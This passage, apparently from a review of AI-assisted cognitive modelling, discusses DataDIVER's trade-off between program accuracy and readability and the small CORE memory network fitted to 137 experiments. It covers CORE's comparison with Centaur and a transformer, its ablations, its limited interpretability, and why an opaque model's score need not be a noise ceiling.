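*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a program loses when it becomes easier to read. Its system, DataDIVER, first searches for the most accurate program regardless of length, then for simpler programs that keep at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the best program's improvement over a hand-made model. The paper measures complexity by Halstead effort, which uses the number of variables and operations in a program to estimate how much work it takes to understand.

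| Improvement the program had to keep | Halstead effort, relative to the most accurate program | How readable Kasenberg and colleagues found it |
|---|---|---|
| No simplification | 100% | Too long and repetitive to interpret readily |
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | Readily understandable |

Across five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, the most accurate programs, which were also the hardest to read, predicted about as well as recurrent networks on average, though slightly worse on the human data. The simplest programs took only about 59% as much effort as the hand-made models. Nearly all the simplified programs also predicted better than the hand-made models, which could therefore have been both simpler and more accurate.

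One of the discovered mechanisms led to the surprising prediction that an earlier reward from an option can make people more likely to switch away from it. In a four-armed bandit task, the programs seemed to update the chosen option's value gradually, but further tests showed that replacing it with the latest reward worked as well. The values of the other options drifted towards the average of recent rewards. Suppose someone presses the same button twice and earns 80 points and then 40. The earlier 80 still makes the person more likely to press that button again under the classic rule, but under the new rule the button's value is 40 and the 80 has raised the value of the other buttons, which encourages switching. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern when they went back to the data.

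They also found that after a long run of presses on one button, a single press of a different one seems to erase the habit. Once a run was long enough, making it longer made people *less* likely to return to the first button, whereas standard models predict that a longer run makes a return more likely.

These checks used existing data, so they are weaker than new experiments. Kasenberg and colleagues regard the programs as hypotheses and warn that they may not match the brain's mechanisms. Still, the 2026 hybrid study, which used a different method, also found evidence against gradual updating.

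### CORE

Tiny networks, hybrids and programs have mostly modelled one task at a time, which is the practice Newell complained about. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) fits one small model to 137 experiments at once. The model, CORE (COntextual Retrieval and Encoding), combines several established ideas about learning and memory. Like Centaur, it reads a transcript of an experiment and predicts the next button press.

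CORE converts the transcript into phonemes, the sounds of speech, and represents each one as a list of 128 numbers. The list passes through six layers, each with four memories that start empty at the beginning of a session. A memory is a matrix H, a table of numbers that links keys to contents. A key works like a label under which something is stored. At each phoneme, the memory changes as follows:

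v = x − H diag(α) k

H ← H diag(α) + diag(β) v kᵀ

Here x is the current input, k is its key, α sets how much of each feature the memory retains, and β sets the learning rates. Multiplying by diag(α) or diag(β) scales each feature separately. H diag(α) k is what the memory already predicts for this key, so v is the prediction error, which the memory stores under the key.

This is closely related to the rule for the two-button task. Every key has length 1, so if p is the memory's prediction, looking up the same key straight after the update returns

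p + β(x − p)

which is the Rescorla–Wagner rule applied to each feature. If the memory contains 0.5 for some feature, the input is 1 and β is 0.3, the new content is 0.65, as in the first example of a bandit. If forgetting first reduces the 0.5 to 0.45, the result is 0.615. A memory that stored the input itself would go from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 1.1, overshooting the thing it was supposed to record.

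To retrieve something, CORE computes a query q and returns Hq, a sum of everything stored, weighted by how closely each key matches the query and reduced by forgetting. Keys, queries, forgetting and learning rates depend on the current input, so the model can learn quickly from feedback and slowly from other parts of the text. The softmax rule converts the last layer's output into a probability for each button.

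CORE has 452,608 parameters, about 155,000 times fewer than the Llama model inside Centaur. Binz and Schulz fitted it to 7,036,442 choices from Psych-201, which took about a day on one graphics processor. They tested it on 597,873 choices from other sessions of the same studies, alongside Centaur and a transformer with the same number of layers and width as CORE. Dividing each model's total score by the number of choices gives the usual per-choice score.

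| Model | Total negative log-likelihood | Average per choice | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Transformer | 329,043 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

CORE did better than the transformer in all 62 studies and better than Centaur in 47.

### Behaviour that CORE reproduces

Centaur predicted choices well but often behaved unlike people when it did experiments on its own. Binz and Schulz tested CORE for this problem by having it do the experiments itself, with as many simulated participants as in the original studies, up to 1,000. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects they checked from the original papers.

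| Area | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 |

Some of the missed effects depend on knowledge from outside the laboratory. For example, CORE failed to detect ungrammatical sentences, having been trained only on transcripts of experiments. Others concern how learning progresses. People who learned two categorisation rules in separate blocks did better than people who practised them mixed together, but CORE didn't show this benefit. It also missed a sign of planning in one two-step experiment, which is unsurprising because it has no planning mechanism. In six cases, the effect went in the right direction but wasn't statistically significant.

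Counting reproduced effects is a more demanding test than predicting the next choice, but some effects are easier to reproduce than others. When a paper had predicted no difference between conditions, CORE passed if its simulated data showed no significant difference, and a model that had learned nothing might pass too. Binz and Schulz report the count for two reduced versions of CORE but not for Centaur or the transformer, so it's hard to say how much of CORE's success is due to its principles.

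### How fair the comparisons are

CORE and Centaur were tested under different conditions. Centaur was trained on Psych-101, while CORE was trained on other participants from the same studies used in the test. Psych-201 is much larger than Psych-101, so some of the test experiments were probably new to Centaur. Binz and Schulz also had a language model rewrite the transcripts, which may have made their format different from Centaur's training data. On experiments and a format it had seen in training, Centaur had an average score of 0.44, the same as CORE's here, though the two scores cover different choices.

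CORE's lead over Centaur therefore doesn't show that CORE would do better on a new experiment. To find out, researchers could keep whole studies out of CORE's training, as Centaur's developers did with the magic-carpet task, or train Centaur's underlying language model on the same seven million choices as CORE.

The transformer is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same choices as CORE. However, its tokeniser splits text into fragments of words, while CORE's splits it into phonemes. Binz and Schulz measured the effect of this difference by giving CORE the transformer's kind of tokeniser. They also removed other components one at a time.

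| Change to CORE | Increase in total score | Increase per choice |
|---|---|---|
| One layer instead of six | 98,916 | 0.165 |
| No forgetting | 13,483 | 0.023 |
| Word fragments instead of phonemes | 7,014 | 0.012 |
| Storing inputs instead of prediction errors | 4,423 | 0.007 |

CORE leads the transformer by 66,471 points. The tokeniser accounts for only about a tenth of this lead, unless it harms a transformer much more than it harms CORE.

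Forgetting and prediction errors don't account for most of the lead either. Even if the effects of forgetting, phonemes and prediction errors were additive, they would total 24,920 points, or 37% of the lead. The number of layers can't explain the rest, since CORE and the transformer both have six. The remainder might come from the way CORE's memory works as a whole, or from a weakness of small transformers trained on this much data. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that CORE's equations are close to those of some recent language models. A comparison with an ordinary recurrent network of the same size would help show whether the psychological principles matter or any compact recurrent memory would work as well.

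### What a person can read from CORE

Binz and Schulz write that CORE's "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". A psychologist can explain what the memory equation does with a given key, learning rate and forgetting factor. But trained matrices produce those quantities, and nobody can readily explain why a particular phoneme gets a particular key. Going by their dimensions, the matrices for keys, queries, learning rates and forgetting contain 393,216 parameters, or 87% of the model. Binz and Schulz accept that these computations lack a theoretical basis and hope to replace them with independently motivated ones.

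CORE would be easier to follow with one layer, because every key would then depend directly on the current phoneme. But that version scores about 0.60 on average, worse than the transformer's 0.55, and it reproduced only 22 of the 67 effects. Most of CORE's accuracy depends on feeding the output of one memory into the next, which also makes the model hard to follow.

Some of CORE's internal quantities behave as psychological theories suggest. Bayesian theories imply that people should learn less from each new observation as evidence accumulates. Binz and Schulz examined the learning rates in CORE's fifth layer in 17 experiments with a series of separate games. On average, 89 of the 128 rates fell during a game. Theories of memory also suggest that people reset their picture of a situation when a new event begins. On average, 94 of the 128 features in the same layer had shorter memories at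 the boundary between games.

These patterns make CORE less opaque than most networks of its size, but they describe groups of features, while the article's graphs show the individual features with the strongest effects. The patterns are also inside the model, so a falling learning rate in CORE is evidence about people only if people make choices in a similar way. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that similarity, since the network that accurately predicted Xie's artificial agents barely responded to their rewards. CORE is more interpretable than Centaur, but it isn't yet an explanatory model.

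### Why an opaque model's score need not be a ceiling

The results for CORE show how far an opaque network can fall below the noise ceiling, which matters to psychologists who revise a theory until it matches such a network. In most of the 62 studies, a much smaller model predicted choices better than Centaur, so Centaur's score there was not a noise ceiling. The comparison was unfair to Centaur, but the conclusion still holds because a noise ceiling should limit every model, including those with better training data.

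The same caution applies to GeCCo. Rmus and colleagues used Centaur to estimate how much of people's behaviour anyone could predict, and concluded from GeCCo's scores that the programs had captured most of it. In the bandit task, however, Centaur's negative log-likelihood averaged 53.6 per participant, about twice the program's 26.2. Part of this gap arises because Rmus and colleagues fit a program's parameters to the people they test it on, while Centaur's weights stay fixed. Even so, Centaur can't show the upper limit of prediction in a task where a short program predicts better.

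Small datasets cause a similar problem. On Kasenberg and colleagues' monkey data, the recurrent network predicted worse than the hand-made model, probably because it had too little data to learn from. DataDIVER's programs improved on the hand-made model, mainly by separating the monkeys' interest in new pictures from the rewards they expected. A psychologist who took the network's score as the best possible would have wrongly concluded that the hand-made model left nothing to explain.
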